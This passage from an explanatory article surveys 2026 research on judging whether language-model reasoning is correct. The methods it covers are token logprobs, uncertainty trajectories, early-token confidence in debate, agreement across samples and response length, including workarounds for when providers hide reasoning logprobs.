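Other researchers use the low-probability tokens or the way uncertainty changes over the response. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages over the least likely tenth of a response's tokens. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, trained classifiers on features such as how steeply uncertainty falls and how straight the decline is. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct responses. On GSM8K, the best AUROC for any of the five small models was 0.807. Classifiers using only the first 300 tokens reached up to 0.801,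 though for some models that may be most of the response. On a set of logic puzzles, the same kind of classifier reached only about 0.52 and 0.55 for two of the five models.

### The first tokens of an argument

Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, found that a model's confidence in the first tokens of a response helps predict how well the response is reasoned. GPT-4o mini debated school essays in two roles, an Advocate who argued for an essay's strengths and a Skeptic who argued for its weaknesses. GPT-5 mini then graded each argument on following instructions, justification and use of evidence, and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence.

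The strongest rank correlation between a logprob measure and a grade was 0.394 for the Advocate and 0.266 for the Skeptic. Measures from the first three to five tokens detected the Advocate's critical failures with AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.759 on the two sets of essays, compared with about 0.63 for the Skeptic. The range of the first three logprobs was the best measure for most grades, but for the Advocate on one set of essays, the median over the whole response was best for every grade.

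These figures are probably somewhat too high because they come from the best of many measures tried on the same data. They also reflect another model's judgment of how good an argument was, which can differ from whether its claims were true.

The opening tokens were useful because they varied most between arguments. In Ma and colleagues' school mathematics problems, the openings were similar and the differences appeared later. The best tokens to read therefore seem to depend on the task, and a developer has to find them by testing on marked answers.

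### When the provider hides the reasoning

All these methods need the logprobs of the reasoning, which users of many commercial models can't get. OpenAI's newest models return no logprobs while reasoning is on. A user can still ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In Althoubi's tests with eight samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.939 on MATH-500 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning on, and 0.830 on four other question sets.

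Reasoning also makes a repeated answer weaker evidence that it is correct. When Qwen3 32B gave two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem, the answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off.

If the provider reports how many tokens a response used, the count is a second signal at no extra cost. Across Althoubi's eight models, response length had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the test, though the two groups overlapped a lot. A token count is most useful for comparing responses to the same question, or to questions of the same kind, because a long response to a hard problem may be normal.

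Some models return logprobs when the user switches reasoning off. The user can then get an answer with reasoning on, ask in a new request with reasoning off whether that answer is true, and read the probability of "True". The model judges the answer without working through the problem, so its judgment is likely to be least reliable on the hard questions that needed reasoning.
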